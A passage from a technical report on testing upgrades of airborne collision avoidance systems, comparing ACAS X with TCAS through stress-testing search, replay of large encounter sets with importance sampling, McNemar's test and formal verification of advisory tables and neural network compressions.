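The last of the four is a double horizontal pass. TCAS predicts that the aircraft will pass safely, limits how fast they may descend or climb, and withdraws the limits after they pass. The aircraft keep turning, meet again, and have an NMAC at 50 seconds despite a second set of RAs. ACAS X avoids the NMAC with a single "do not descend" to one aircraft. Simulated encounters last at most 50 seconds, so anything later would not have counted for either system.

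TCAS reverses its advisories in three of these four encounters. ACAS X reverses no advisories in its three failures. Those failures come from advisories that arrive too late or point the wrong way after the aircraft have crossed. Lee and colleagues chose these examples by hand from 67 encounters with an NMAC, so the proportions may differ in the full set.

### What the probability densities mean

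For each example, Lee and colleagues give the probability density of the pilots' commands under the airspace model.

| System with the NMAC | Encounter | Time of NMAC | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | both aircraft at high vertical rates | 40 s | 1.7 · 10⁻¹⁹ |
| ACAS X | fast climb with a turn | 45 s | 2.7 · 10⁻⁴ |
| ACAS X | turns only | 40 s | 4.3 · 10⁻¹¹ |
| TCAS | reversal before crossing | 41 s | 6.6 · 10⁻¹² |
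| TCAS | double horizontal pass | 50 s | 2.2 · 10⁻¹⁴ |
| TCAS | triple altitude crossing | 40 s | 1.5 · 10⁻⁹ |
| TCAS | vertical chase | 43 s | 8.4 · 10⁻⁹ |

These numbers are densities, not probabilities, so a value of 1.7 · 10⁻¹⁹ does not mean that the encounter happens once in six billion billion flights. As in the reward, the size of the density depends on the units and on how many random commands the encounter contains. An encounter contains fewer random commands when it ends early or when the pilots spend a long time following RAs.

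Multiplying over 40 or more seconds also turns a modest difference in how unusual the flying is at each moment into a very large one. The density of the fast climb with a turn is more than a million billion times that of the encounter with two high vertical rates. The geometric mean of the factors per second is 0.83 for the first and 0.34 for the second, a ratio of about two and a half.

Lee and colleagues use the densities to rank encounters, which is reasonable if the gaps are large. They note, for instance, that the triple crossing and the vertical chase are more likely under their model than the other two TCAS failures. The densities can't show how rare any of the seven encounters is, because the articles don't give the densities of ordinary encounters for comparison. The densities also cover only what happens after the start of an encounter, so an implausible starting position does not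 lower them.

### Rare cases and late alerts

Lee and colleagues judged all the NMACs they found with ACAS X to be operationally rare. They give reasons for individual cases, but no general criterion or estimate of frequency. They call the combination of a turn with a very fast climb "operationally very rare", yet the encounter with that combination has the highest density of the seven, about 30,000 times that of the next one. The airspace model may make such maneuvers too likely, or the density may be high for the technical reasons above.

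The paper doesn't report whether the TCAS failures are also rare, so its finding that the regressions are rare doesn't establish that they are rarer than the improvements.

The main lesson for the designers was about when to alert. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts because many conflicts resolve themselves while the system waits. The delay matters little when both aircraft are nearly level, but when their altitudes converge at 140 feet per second, each second of waiting removes 140 feet of the space they need to level off. Lee and colleagues conclude that a designer has to weigh how often these fast-converging encounters happen against the effect of earlier alerts on much more common traffic.

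The encounters support this conclusion unevenly. In the fast climb with a turn and in the encounter with turns only, TCAS succeeded with earlier RAs, as the explanation predicts. Lee and colleagues also apply the explanation to the encounter with two high vertical rates, but TCAS issued no RA there. An earlier RA from ACAS X might have worked, but the comparison shows only that TCAS succeeded without one. The more specific fault in that encounter is that ACAS X strengthened an advisory whose direction the crossing had made wrong.

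Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the ACAS X team. They write that their results contributed to the certification case, but they do not name any design change that came from DAST. In September 2018, RTCA, which sets standards for aviation equipment in the United States, accepted ACAS X as the replacement for TCAS.

### Limits of the simulation

The 28 encounters with an NMAC came from a version of ACAS X that was not final, and later changes can remove a regression or introduce another. Development continued after acceptance, and the *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* evaluates a further change against TCAS 7.1. A tester can check for the old regressions by replaying the saved seeds on the new version. At the speed of the original searches, replaying all 28 in both simulators would take less than two minutes, but finding new regressions would require another search.

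The assumption that pilots respond perfectly may matter more. *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa* (van Beek, 2021), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared the two systems in a different simulator that can add random errors to the sensors and to the pilots' responses. Van Beek ran each encounter with random errors 10,000 times. The errors significantly affected the probability of an NMAC and which RAs the systems issued and when. They also reduced the average vertical distance between the aircraft at closest approach. ACAS Xa generally still had the lower NMAC probability.

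She then made the errors worse one at a time. Both systems were most sensitive to the same three settings: the probability that a pilot responds to the first RA, the average delay before the pilot acts, and the spread of the altimeter error. The NMAC probability of ACAS Xa rose almost in proportion to the error, while TCAS was generally less sensitive. So assuming that pilots respond promptly and follow the RA probably helps ACAS X more than TCAS. A search that also varied the pilots' responses might find more regressions than the ten starting positions produced, though it would find more TCAS failures too.

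van Beek also found that vertical movement affects the two systems differently. When one aircraft kept a constant vertical speed throughout the encounter, ACAS Xa had a higher NMAC probability if that aircraft was climbing than if it was descending. The reverse was true for TCAS. That fits the regression with a fast climb, although the results reverse again when the aircraft levels off before the closest approach.

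Operational validation studies also mainly used simulations without random errors, as Stroeve (2023) notes in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* Lee and colleagues mention random models for sensors, aircraft and pilot responses as possible future work. DAST could handle these models without changes to the search, as long as the seed also controls their random draws.

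The simulator also leaves out the effect of traffic alerts on pilots. A pilot who has received an alert is less likely to maneuver toward the other aircraft, so the simulation makes sudden, dangerous maneuvers more likely than they are in practice.

Some of the starting positions may also be unrealistic. In the regression with turns only, the aircraft begin close together, heading apart but turning toward each other, and Lee and colleagues say it is unclear how they would have got there. The simulation begins at that moment and doesn't require a plausible flight leading up to it. With only ten productive starting positions, even two or three unrealistic ones would noticeably change the comparison.

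Lee and colleagues also do not report checking any regression with fresh continuations, so a reader can't tell how much of each ACAS X failure was luck. This matters most in the encounter with two high vertical rates, where TCAS issued no resolution advisory and the pilots' vertical commands in the TCAS run therefore stayed random throughout.

### What the search was compared with

The evidence that the search algorithm works comes from a test on a single system, an earlier ACAS X prototype (version 0.8.5). Lee and colleagues ran tree search and random sampling from 100 starting positions with two aircraft, giving each method the same computing time on a laptop, up to about 2,500 seconds per position. They matched time instead of the number of simulations because tree search also spends time maintaining its tree. Each method returned the best encounter it had found.

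Tree search had higher average returns and found more NMACs as the time budget increased, while random sampling found none at any budget. This is good evidence that tree search is better at finding a failure from a given starting position. But both methods were limited to the same 100 starting positions, and a tester who samples at random would normally draw a new one each time. Many failures may depend on an unusual start, which a sample of 100 positions will mostly miss.

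DAST was not tested this way, and a rough calculation suggests that it would not obviously find more regressions than random sampling. The ACAS X experiment ran 8.1 million pairs of simulations, 3,000 from each of 2,700 starting positions. In a separate evaluation, ACAS Xa 0.10.3 had an NMAC in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters drawn from the same airspace model. At that rate, 8.1 million random encounters would contain about 1,400 ACAS X failures. If TCAS handled only one in a hundred of those encounters successfully, the sample would contain about 14 regressions, nearly all from different starting positions. DAST found ten.

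The true figure could be much lower. The safety evaluations of ACAS X included sensor noise and altimeter errors, and failures are probably rarer in a simulator with perfect sensors and pilots. Random sampling also found no NMACs in the single-system test, which suggests a lower figure. Running random pairs in the DAST simulator for the same 8,100 processor-hours would settle the question.

Search followed by replay is a stronger competitor, and Lee and colleagues did not compare DAST with it either. At AST's find rate of 18 in 100 starting positions, the search would find an NMAC from about 490 of 2,700 starting positions. The method would match DAST's ten if TCAS handled the replayed failure in only about 2 percent of those cases.

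This estimate uses a find rate from an older prototype, which was tested with fewer repetitions and, as far as the longer article shows, without the penalty for pilots who accelerate against an advisory. AST would find fewer failures if those involving such pilots were excluded. TCAS might also fail in nearly all of the encounters that AST finds. A fair test would start both methods from the same positions with equal computing time, then count the positions from which each finds a regression that recurs with new random draws.

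## Replaying large sets of encounters through both systems

Testers usually judge an upgrade by running the old and new systems through the same large set of encounters and comparing how often each fails. This method involves no search and, unlike DAST, yields a failure rate. Europe assessed ACAS Xa this way, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a partnership for research on European air traffic management.

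### Where the encounters come from

Most sets come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they are close together. Katz and colleagues describe how engineers build one by finding the close approaches in a large body of radar tracks and extracting variables such as altitude and speed. The engineers then fit a joint probability distribution to these variables, so that simulated aircraft at high altitude also tend to fly fast.

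LLCEM, the Lincoln Laboratory model that supplied the encounters for DAST, was built from nine months of radar data from the United States. According to *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009), the data cover over 24 million flight hours and include 393,077 encounters, or one every 61 flight hours. About 0.3 percent of the encounters would end in an NMAC if neither aircraft carried an avoidance system.

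In their simulator, the model scripts each pilot's maneuvers, and an avoidance system changes the flight only by issuing an RA. Both systems therefore face the same script. This is the fixed-disturbance option described earlier, so luck after the two runs diverge matters much less than in DAST.

Since only three encounters in a thousand would be dangerous, plain sampling wastes most of the computing time. Espindle and colleagues used importance sampling, which draws dangerous encounters too often on purpose and then corrects for it. Each encounter gets a weight

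w = p / q

where p is its probability density under the airspace model and q is its density under the sampling scheme. The estimated NMAC rate is the sum of the weights of the failed encounters, divided by the number of encounters. In their scheme, 95 percent of the draws had a planned horizontal miss distance under 500 feet and 47.5 percent had a planned vertical one under 100 feet. About 45 percent of the sampled encounters were therefore headed for an NMAC, 150 times the natural share, and each of these counted for about 1/150 of an encounter on average. The weighted sample settled on the same rate as a plain one, 0.0030 without any avoidance system, after far fewer draws.

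Recorded radar tracks are the other source of encounters. Each simulated aircraft follows its recorded track until an avoidance system issues an RA, and then a pilot model takes over. The geometry is real, but the recorded pilots were often already responding to their own TCAS. The recorded advisories are also hard to reproduce. Espindle and colleagues replicated only about a quarter of the advisory sequences from 518 encounters recorded near Boston.

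### ACAS X and TCAS on the same sets

Lee and colleagues reproduce an unpublished comparison that the FAA compiled from Lincoln Laboratory studies. The last column here is calculated from the two before it.

| Measure | Set | Encounters | TCAS 7.1 | ACAS Xa 0.10.3 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC probability | LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.179 · 10⁻⁴ | 1.744 · 10⁻⁴ | 20.0% |
| NMAC probability | SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.361 · 10⁻⁴ | 3.627 · 10⁻⁴ | 16.8% |
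| NMAC probability | SA01 | 100,000 | 4.106 · 10⁻² | 1.873 · 10⁻² | 54.4% |
| Alerts, by aircraft | TRAMS | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52.0% |
| Alerts in level flight 500 feet apart | TRAMS | 175,184 | 14,912 | 9,919 | 33.5% |
| Altitude crossings | TRAMS | 293,101 | 3,196 | 1,582 | 50.5% |
| Reversed advisories | TRAMS | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46.0% |

Lee and colleagues report a 19.57 percent reduction for LLCEM, but the rates beside it give 19.96 percent. The reductions in the other rows match their rates. The SA01 set is named after a known weakness in how TCAS reverses its advisories. TCAS fails almost 190 times as often on SA01 as on LLCEM, so the 54 percent figure applies to one difficult kind of encounter, not to average traffic.

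Read as plain proportions, the LLCEM rates correspond to about 1,298 NMACs with TCAS and 1,039 with ACAS X. With R for the unknown number of regressions, the paired table is:

| | TCAS avoids an NMAC | TCAS has an NMAC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ACAS X avoids an NMAC** | 5,954,830 − R | 259 + R | 5,955,089 |
| **ACAS X has an NMAC** | R | 1,039 − R | 1,039 |
| **Total** | 5,954,830 | 1,298 | 5,956,128 |

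Improvements exceed regressions by 259, and R can be anything from 0 to 1,039.

Finding R would have taken little computation. A tester who already has the new system's results needs to replay only its failures on the old one, which here means about one encounter in 5,700. These replays give R and the number of shared failures, and the number of improvements can then be calculated from TCAS's overall failure rate. Lee and colleagues mention the general approach of generating encounters with the new system and replaying them on the baseline, and cite Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson's *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (2013), one of the random-sampling studies with results favoring ACAS X.

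The counts of 1,298 and 1,039 are correct only if every encounter has equal weight. Lee and colleagues don't state whether the rates are weighted, but Espindle and colleagues used weights with the same airspace model. If these rates are weighted too, the actual numbers of simulated NMACs are different and probably larger.

The LLCEM row probably also mixes several kinds of encounter. Its TCAS rate is about 7 percent of the rate without any avoidance system. Espindle and colleagues found that this ratio was 1.6 percent when both aircraft carried TCAS 7.1 and both pilots complied, and 12 percent when only one aircraft carried it, so the row's figure lies between the two. With two compliant pilots, as in the DAST experiments, TCAS would fail about 5 times in 100,000 encounters instead of 22. If ACAS X failures fell in the same proportion, the earlier estimate of 1,400 failures in 8.1 million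 random encounters would drop to a few hundred, and random sampling would look less competitive with DAST.

The way TRAMS collects encounters may bias the alert figures. TRAMS is a network of receivers at radar sites that store the RAs transmitted by passing aircraft. If the TRAMS set comes from these receivers, it contains only encounters in which TCAS issued an RA and omits those in which only ACAS X would alert. One of the regressions that DAST found was such an encounter. ACAS X may well halve the alerts in situations where TCAS alerts, but the reduction across all traffic is probably smaller.

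### When the baseline is no system at all

Aviation has its own terms for comparing the same encounters with and without an avoidance system. An unresolved NMAC happens in both cases. An induced NMAC happens only with the system, because the pilot followed an advisory that led to it. In this report's terms, an induced NMAC is a regression against having no system.

Testers divide the numbers of unresolved and induced NMACs by the number that occur without the system. The two shares add up to the risk ratio, which is the risk with the system divided by the risk without it. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009) gives the international goal. For every 100 NMACs that would occur without TCAS, it should resolve 90 and induce no more than 2.

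Espindle and colleagues calculated these shares for TCAS 7.0 and its successor 7.1, with TCAS on both aircraft.

| Pilots | Version | Unresolved | Induced | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow their RAs | 7.0 | 1.30% | 0.31% | 1.61% |
| Both follow their RAs | 7.1 | 1.28% | 0.31% | 1.59% |
| One ignores the RA | 7.0 | 5.36% | 4.49% | 9.85% |
| One ignores the RA | 7.1 | 5.34% | 4.27% | 9.61% |

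When one pilot ignores the RA, unresolved risk rises about fourfold and induced risk about fourteenfold, because the other pilot may maneuver assuming that both will comply.

The split between unresolved and induced risk shows a designer whether the system does too little or does harm, but it can't replace a direct comparison of two versions. An induced share of 0.31 percent in both versions could come from the same encounters or from different ones. A new version can also fail to resolve an NMAC that the old version resolved. That is a regression, but the table would list it as "unresolved".

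### An earlier upgrade: TCAS 7.0 to 7.1

The change from 7.0 to 7.1 is better documented in this respect than the change to ACAS X, because Lincoln Laboratory reported regressions and improvements separately.

In version 6.04a, two TCAS units that had agreed on directions could not change them. Version 7.0 let them reverse if the situation got worse, but according to *TCAS II version 7.1*, it sometimes did not reverse an RA even though two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. This could happen when one pilot followed a controller or avoided the other aircraft by eye while the other pilot followed TCAS. European modelers noticed the problem, known as SA01, in early 2000. Espindle and colleagues report that experts consider it a factor in a near miss over Japan in January 2001, which injured people on board, and in the Überlingen collision the following year.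 TCAS did not reverse its first RA in either case.

Version 7.1 changed the reversal rules. It also replaced the spoken advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster.

Chludzinski evaluated the new version on about 8.4 million encounters that an FAA simulation program had built to be difficult. The program varies vertical speeds, accelerations and planned separations somewhat beyond what is typical in US airspace and times the maneuvers to be as difficult as possible for TCAS. She counted a failure whenever the aircraft passed less than 100 feet apart vertically. Because the encounters are deliberately hard, she treats the failures as cases to understand rather than as a measure of risk.

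She calls the improvements "new Saves" and the regressions "new NMACs".

| Situation | Improvements | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot ignores the RA | 648 | 40 |
| Other aircraft has no TCAS | 223 | 18 |
| Both pilots follow their RAs | 0 | 23 |

Across all rows, the upgrade produced 871 improvements and 81 regressions, a clear gain. But in the last row, where both pilots followed TCAS's instructions, it only made things worse.

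In most of those 23 regressions, an aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 feet per minute got an RA to go the other way. It took a long time to turn around, and TCAS's estimate of its vertical speed lagged. The two aircraft therefore appeared to be moving vertically in the same direction, so the new rules reversed the RAs needlessly. In 21 of the 23, both aircraft reported altitude in 100-foot steps, which Chludzinski expects to be a rare combination with version 7.1. She concluded that the regressions were undesirable but "not a cause for alarm".

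An early version of the new rules also tried to correct some poor reversals between two compliant pilots, a fault that had turned up only in simulation. Replaying encounters through both systems showed that the new rules had made performance with two compliant pilots worse, and Lincoln Laboratory traced the decline to that addition. The designers withdrew it so that the rest of the change could go ahead.

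Espindle and colleagues ran the same upgrade on 500,000 weighted encounters from LLCEM, which gives rates. They call the rate of improvements the status-quo risk, since an airline accepts those failures by keeping the old version, and the rate of regressions the upgrade risk. In events per billion flight hours:

| Situation | Status-quo risk (improvements) | Upgrade risk (regressions) |
|---|---|---|
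| Both pilots follow their RAs | 11.8 | 0.67 |
| One pilot ignores the RA | 187 | 6.3 |
| Other aircraft has no TCAS | 105 | 1.6 |

In the report's table, improvements outnumber regressions by about 18, 30 and 66 to 1, but its text gives the last two ratios as 3.7 and 8. Improvements minus regressions should equal the difference between the two versions' failure rates. The two figures agree in the first row, at about 11 per billion hours, but in the second row the subtraction gives 181, while the published failure rates differ by only about 140. Neither discrepancy changes which version is safer.

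When both pilots comply, the two studies disagree. There are no improvements on the stress set, but improvements outnumber regressions 18 to 1 on LLCEM. This is partly because Espindle and colleagues gave every TCAS aircraft an altimeter that reports in 25-foot steps, which excludes the combination behind 21 of Chludzinski's 23 regressions. An earlier study that applied only the new reversal rules to a model of European traffic also found slightly higher risk when both pilots complied. Espindle and colleagues attribute their gain mainly to the new level-off advisory.

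### Testing the difference

Encounters on which the two systems have different outcomes are called discordant pairs. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only these. If the two systems fail equally often, each discordant pair is as likely to be an improvement as a regression, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

(I − R)² / (I + R)

where I is the number of improvements and R the number of regressions. If the systems are equally good, it exceeds 3.84 about one time in twenty. Encounters that both systems pass or both fail don't enter into it, however many there are.

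A tester can apply the test to the paired table for LLCEM without knowing R. The statistic ranges from 259, with no regressions and 259 improvements, down to 259² / 2,337, or about 29, with 1,039 regressions and 1,298 improvements. So if the rates are plain proportions, ACAS X's advantage on this set is not due to chance, whatever the number of regressions. The lower figure is roughly what a tester would get from running each system on its own separate set of encounters. Pairing helps because it removes the shared failures, and it helps most when there are many of them. For weighted encounters, the tester has to replace the counts with sums of weights and the denominator with the sum of the squared weights.

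Chludzinski's three rows give 537, 174 and 23. All three differences appear to be beyond doubt, including the one that goes against the upgrade. If each of 23 discordant pairs were equally likely to favor either system, all 23 would favor the same one about once in four million tries.

That calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but Chludzinski's are not. The FAA's program generates encounters by stepping through combinations of parameters, so neighboring encounters are nearly identical and tend to fail together. The 28 NMACs that DAST found from only ten starting positions have the same problem. Chludzinski sorted the results into groups with similar geometry and the same sequence of RAs, and examined one encounter from each group. When one pilot ignored the RA, she had 30 groups of improvements and 14 of regressions. When the other aircraft had no TCAS, she had 20 and 7. Both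 test statistics are about 6, which still favors version 7.1, but much less strongly than 537 does. She used slightly different criteria to group improvements and regressions, so this comparison is rough.

A significant result also doesn't make the regressions acceptable. McNemar's test checks whether improvements outnumber regressions, and 648 against 40 is easily significant, but someone still has to look at the 40 regressions. Chludzinski's group-by-group inspection found, for example, that in some marginal encounters the new level-off advisory shifted a later, stronger RA by one second, which was enough to cause an NMAC.

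### How many encounters a rare regression needs

To find a regression that occurs at a rate of r per encounter, a tester needs about 3/r random encounters, which is where the earlier figure of 300,000 for a rate of one in 100,000 comes from. Conversely, if a set of N encounters contains no regressions, the rate is below 3/N with 95 percent confidence. For a set the size of LLCEM's, that limit is about one in two million.

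Measuring the rate of regressions takes many more encounters than finding one. The random error in a count of n events is about √n, so a tester needs around 100 regressions to know the rate to within 20 percent. If regressions occur once in a million encounters, the tester needs three million encounters to see one and 100 million to measure the rate.

Regressions can be rare in practice. For TCAS 7.1 with two compliant pilots, the upgrade risk of 0.67 per billion flight hours and one encounter every 61 hours imply one regression in about 24 million encounters. An unweighted sample would need some 73 million encounters to have a good chance of containing one, about the size of the SAVAL set. Espindle and colleagues could estimate the rate from 500,000 only because they weighted the encounters. If the regressions came from encounters that were headed for an NMAC anyway, each would have counted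 for about 1/150, and the regression estimate would rest on roughly three simulated encounters and the improvement estimate on about 50. They give no margin of error for either. Improvements clearly outnumber regressions, but the figure of 0.67 could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

Larger sets make such estimates more reliable. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* uses encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. Regressions as rare as those of TCAS 7.1 would appear about 20 times in a set of that size.

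### What replay misses

A rate from replay is only as accurate as the encounter model, and models of different airspace produce quite different rates. When one pilot ignores the RA, the risk ratio of TCAS 7.0 is 9.85 percent on the US model and 23.1 percent on the European one. Espindle and colleagues attribute this partly to how much the aircraft climb and descend. Between 60 and 75 percent of the aircraft in the US model fly level, compared with 35 to 55 percent in the European one, and TCAS has more trouble tracking an aircraft that is changing altitude. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reports that in December 2008 an FAA representative called it premature to consider a timeline for requiring version 7.1 worldwide, partly because the risk levels in the United States and Europe differed.

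The set contains only encounters that the model can generate. Before LLCEM, each simulated aircraft could make only one maneuver per encounter. This would have made it hard to produce encounters like the double horizontal pass that DAST found, where the aircraft meet a second time because they keep turning. LLCEM covers only pairs of aircraft. *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis* (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2009) found that encounters with several aircraft were rarer than those with two but more frequent than expected, and that nobody had yet analyzed the TCAS rules for them with an encounter model.

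Replay will still miss regressions that occur in fewer than about one in N of the model's encounters, but a tester can find some of these by search and then estimate how often they occur. The tester first describes the type of encounter, for example two aircraft converging vertically at more than 70 feet per second each, and uses importance sampling to draw many encounters of that type. Running both systems on these encounters and weighting the results gives an estimate of how often this type causes regressions in ordinary traffic. Lee and colleagues had the airspace model needed to do this for each of their ACAS X failures, and the resulting rates could have backed up their judgment that the failures were operationally rare.

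## Proving where two systems can differ

Neither search nor replay can rule out a regression. A proof can, within a mathematical model of the encounter. For an upgrade, the statement to prove is:

*For every starting state and every sequence of disturbances, if the baseline avoids an NMAC, the system under test avoids one too.*

The simplest way to prove that a new system never fails where the old one succeeds would be to show that it never fails at all. No collision avoidance system can meet that standard, so researchers have studied narrower questions about ACAS X. Lee and colleagues note that these studies cover only its core components and mostly simplify how aircraft and pilots behave, because exhaustive methods don't scale to the full system.

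### ACAS X against a region proved safe

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) began by using geometry, rather than the ACAS X table, to derive a safe region for each advisory. This region is the set of relative positions and speeds from which a pilot can follow the advisory without an NMAC. Suppose a descending aircraft is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The slowest compliant response is to accelerate upward at a quarter of g until the aircraft reaches that rate, then hold it. A compliant pilot is always on or above this path, so there can be no NMAC if the other aircraft is always more than 100 feet below the path or more than 500 feet from it horizontally.

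They proved the regions correct with KeYmaera, a program for proofs about systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The sensors are perfect.
- The other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed and carries no avoidance system.
- The aircraft with ACAS X doesn't turn.
- Its pilot starts to comply within a fixed delay, and may accelerate up or down at as much as a third of g before then.
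- The pilot then keeps following the advisory indefinitely.

Jeannin and colleagues then compared the regions with the advisory that the ACAS X table gives at each of its 648.6 billion grid points. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety condition and some other advisory met it. This resembles a search for regressions against a hypothetical baseline that issues a provably safe advisory whenever one exists. With a three-second delay, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3 percent of the points. At the rest, either the table's advisory met the condition or no advisory did.

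In one counterexample, the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The other aircraft is 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, and is descending at the same rate. They close horizontally at 180 feet per second, so one passes over the other after 22 seconds. If neither pilot did anything, the climbing aircraft would gain 2,220 feet relative to the other in that time and pass about 1,000 feet above it. But ACAS X issues "do not climb". The pilot levels off after gaining another 155 feet, while the other aircraft descends 1,110 feet. They pass 67 feet apart, which is an NMAC.

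DAST found a similar failure in the encounter with two high vertical rates, where ACAS X also made the pilots level off. Jeannin and colleagues traced their case mainly to the table's poor estimates of the time until the aircraft meet, and the developers began to improve those estimates.

Some counterexamples are only barely NMACs. In one, the other aircraft is 1,000 feet above, almost overhead, and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, and the table issues no advisory. If the lower pilot climbs for one second and only then gets an instruction to descend, an NMAC occurs 24 seconds after the start. The aircraft are then 484 feet apart horizontally and 99.84 feet apart vertically, and three more inches of vertical separation would have prevented the NMAC.

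### Letting later advisories correct earlier ones

The proof in the 2015 study assumes that the first advisory stays in force, so it rejects advisories that ACAS X would later correct. ACAS X deliberately starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it if necessary, so a counterexample is often not a failure of the system. When the team turned many of the counterexamples into test encounters for the full system, ACAS X resolved many of them with later advisories.

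Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, derived a weaker condition, under which an advisory passes if some later advisory can still guarantee safety. This reduced the number of counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration.

In one of the remaining cases, the first advisory leaves the pilot with no safe follow-up. Both aircraft are descending, 300 feet apart vertically and 1,500 feet apart horizontally, and they are closing slowly at 90 feet per second. The table tells the pilot, who is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, to maintain the descent. The strongest possible follow-up, a descent at 2,500 feet per minute, adds too little speed to get clear, and by then it is too late to climb. If ACAS X had first issued "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet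 per minute", the encounter could have ended safely.

These counts don't measure risk, because the designers of ACAS X placed grid points more densely where encounters are dangerous, and the grid includes combinations of speeds that aircraft rarely fly. The percentage also depends on the denominator. In the 2016 article, the stricter check covers only the 196 billion points with no earlier advisory in force, and 15 billion is about 8 percent of those.

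The comparison also doesn't cover the states between grid points, where ACAS X interpolates. Interpolation can make an advisory the best choice in the middle of a cell even if it is not the best at any corner. For this reason, Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. They proved the regions safe, but the claim that ACAS X stays inside them is established only at the points they checked.

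Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently, so its safe regions no longer depend on the other aircraft flying straight ahead. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows that a safety condition can be rewritten without repeating the whole proof. It transfers the ACAS X theorem from a formula for the safe region that made the proof easier to an equivalent formula that is easier to compute.

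### Exact probabilities in a coarse model

Probabilistic model checking replaces the real encounter with a finite set of states and computes the exact probability of an event, such as an NMAC, from each state. In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) used it on a version of ACAS X that they rebuilt from earlier Lincoln Laboratory publications. Their model rounds the height difference and the two aircraft's vertical rates to 21 values each. Together with the advisory, the pilot's response and 40 one-second steps, this gives 4.8 million states. Both aircraft change their vertical rates at random. After a first advisory, the pilot has a one-in-six chance of starting to comply in each second, so the average delay is five seconds.

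From the worst starting state, the probability of an NMAC was 6.9 in 10,000. It was 2.3 in 100 million when counting only encounters in which the pilot always responded at once. Slow responses therefore caused nearly all the NMACs in this model, which fits van Beek's finding that pilot response was among the settings that affected ACAS Xa most.

The study also identified two kinds of questionable advice. In the first, the aircraft fly level within 100 feet of the same altitude with no advisory in force, and the table issues none during the last 12 seconds, although an NMAC is likely. The probability that an encounter reaches such a state is at most 0.3 percent. In the second, ACAS X issues a climb advisory, withdraws it two seconds later, and then issues a descend advisory. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suggest that the penalties may encourage this, because withdrawing an advisory and then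 issuing the opposite one incurs a smaller penalty than reversing it directly.

Genin, Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system*, computed the probability of an event and the most likely sequence leading to it, for every state in their model. AST searches from one starting position at a time and may miss the most likely sequence. Model checking finds it exactly, but only for the simplified encounter, so Genin and colleagues checked many of their observations in more detailed simulations of the full system.

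Simplification can change the result of a comparison. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou computed a new table on a finer grid and compared it with the original.

| Grid used for the comparison | Table | NMAC probability | Expected alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser | original | 4.85 · 10⁻⁴ | 0.6310 |
| Coarser | new | 4.19 · 10⁻⁴ | 0.6306 |
| Finer | original | 2.90 · 10⁻⁴ | 0.6245 |
| Finer | new | 2.31 · 10⁻⁴ | 0.6308 |

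The new table has fewer NMACs than the original on both grids. It has slightly fewer alerts on the coarser grid but about 1 percent more on the finer one. Simulation without a grid put the original table's NMAC probability at about 2.5 · 10⁻⁴, roughly half the estimate from the coarser grid.

Even exact probabilities for each system don't give the number of regressions, for the same reason that failure rates from replay don't. To find the regressions, the model has to contain both systems. On von Essen and Giannakopoulou's grid, if the other aircraft flies the same way in both runs, the runs share only that aircraft's vertical rate. Each run has 5,733 combinations of height difference, own vertical rate, advisory and pilot response, so a joint model has 21 · 5,733² states per second of the encounter, or about 690 million, compared with 120,393 for a model of one system. If the height difference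 and the vertical rates each take 101 values instead of 21, the joint model has 1.8 trillion states per second. A proof about two versions of ACAS X therefore looks feasible on a coarse grid but much harder on a fine one. With TCAS as the baseline, the model would also need to include the internal memory of the TCAS program.

### A network in place of a table

The ACAS X tables are large, and aircraft computers have limited memory. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) proposed training neural networks to reproduce the tables. The tables are the baseline here, and the networks are meant to save memory without changing the advice.

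A network can match the table's costs closely and still give different advice, because the system issues whichever advisory has the lowest cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that the table gives a weak right turn a cost of 10.0 and no turn a cost of 10.2. If the network overestimates the first by 0.15 and underestimates the second by 0.15, it gives 10.15 and 10.05 and advises no turn instead of a weak right. The same average error could be harmless in a state where the costs are 10 and 40.

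Agreement on advisories is a better measure, but a high percentage can be misleading. If the network and the table agreed in 99 percent of states and disagreements were independent, they would disagree at least once in about a third of 40-second encounters with one advisory per second, since 0.99⁴⁰ is about 0.67. In practice, disagreements cluster near the boundaries where the best advisory changes, and many encounters that need an advisory cross one of these boundaries.

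Closed-loop analysis accounts for how each advisory changes the aircraft's path and how the new position becomes the network's next input. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) applies this analysis to networks for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, whose early prototype issued left-turn and right-turn advisories. The method rounds the aircraft's states to a grid and works backward from collisions to the states that could lead to them.

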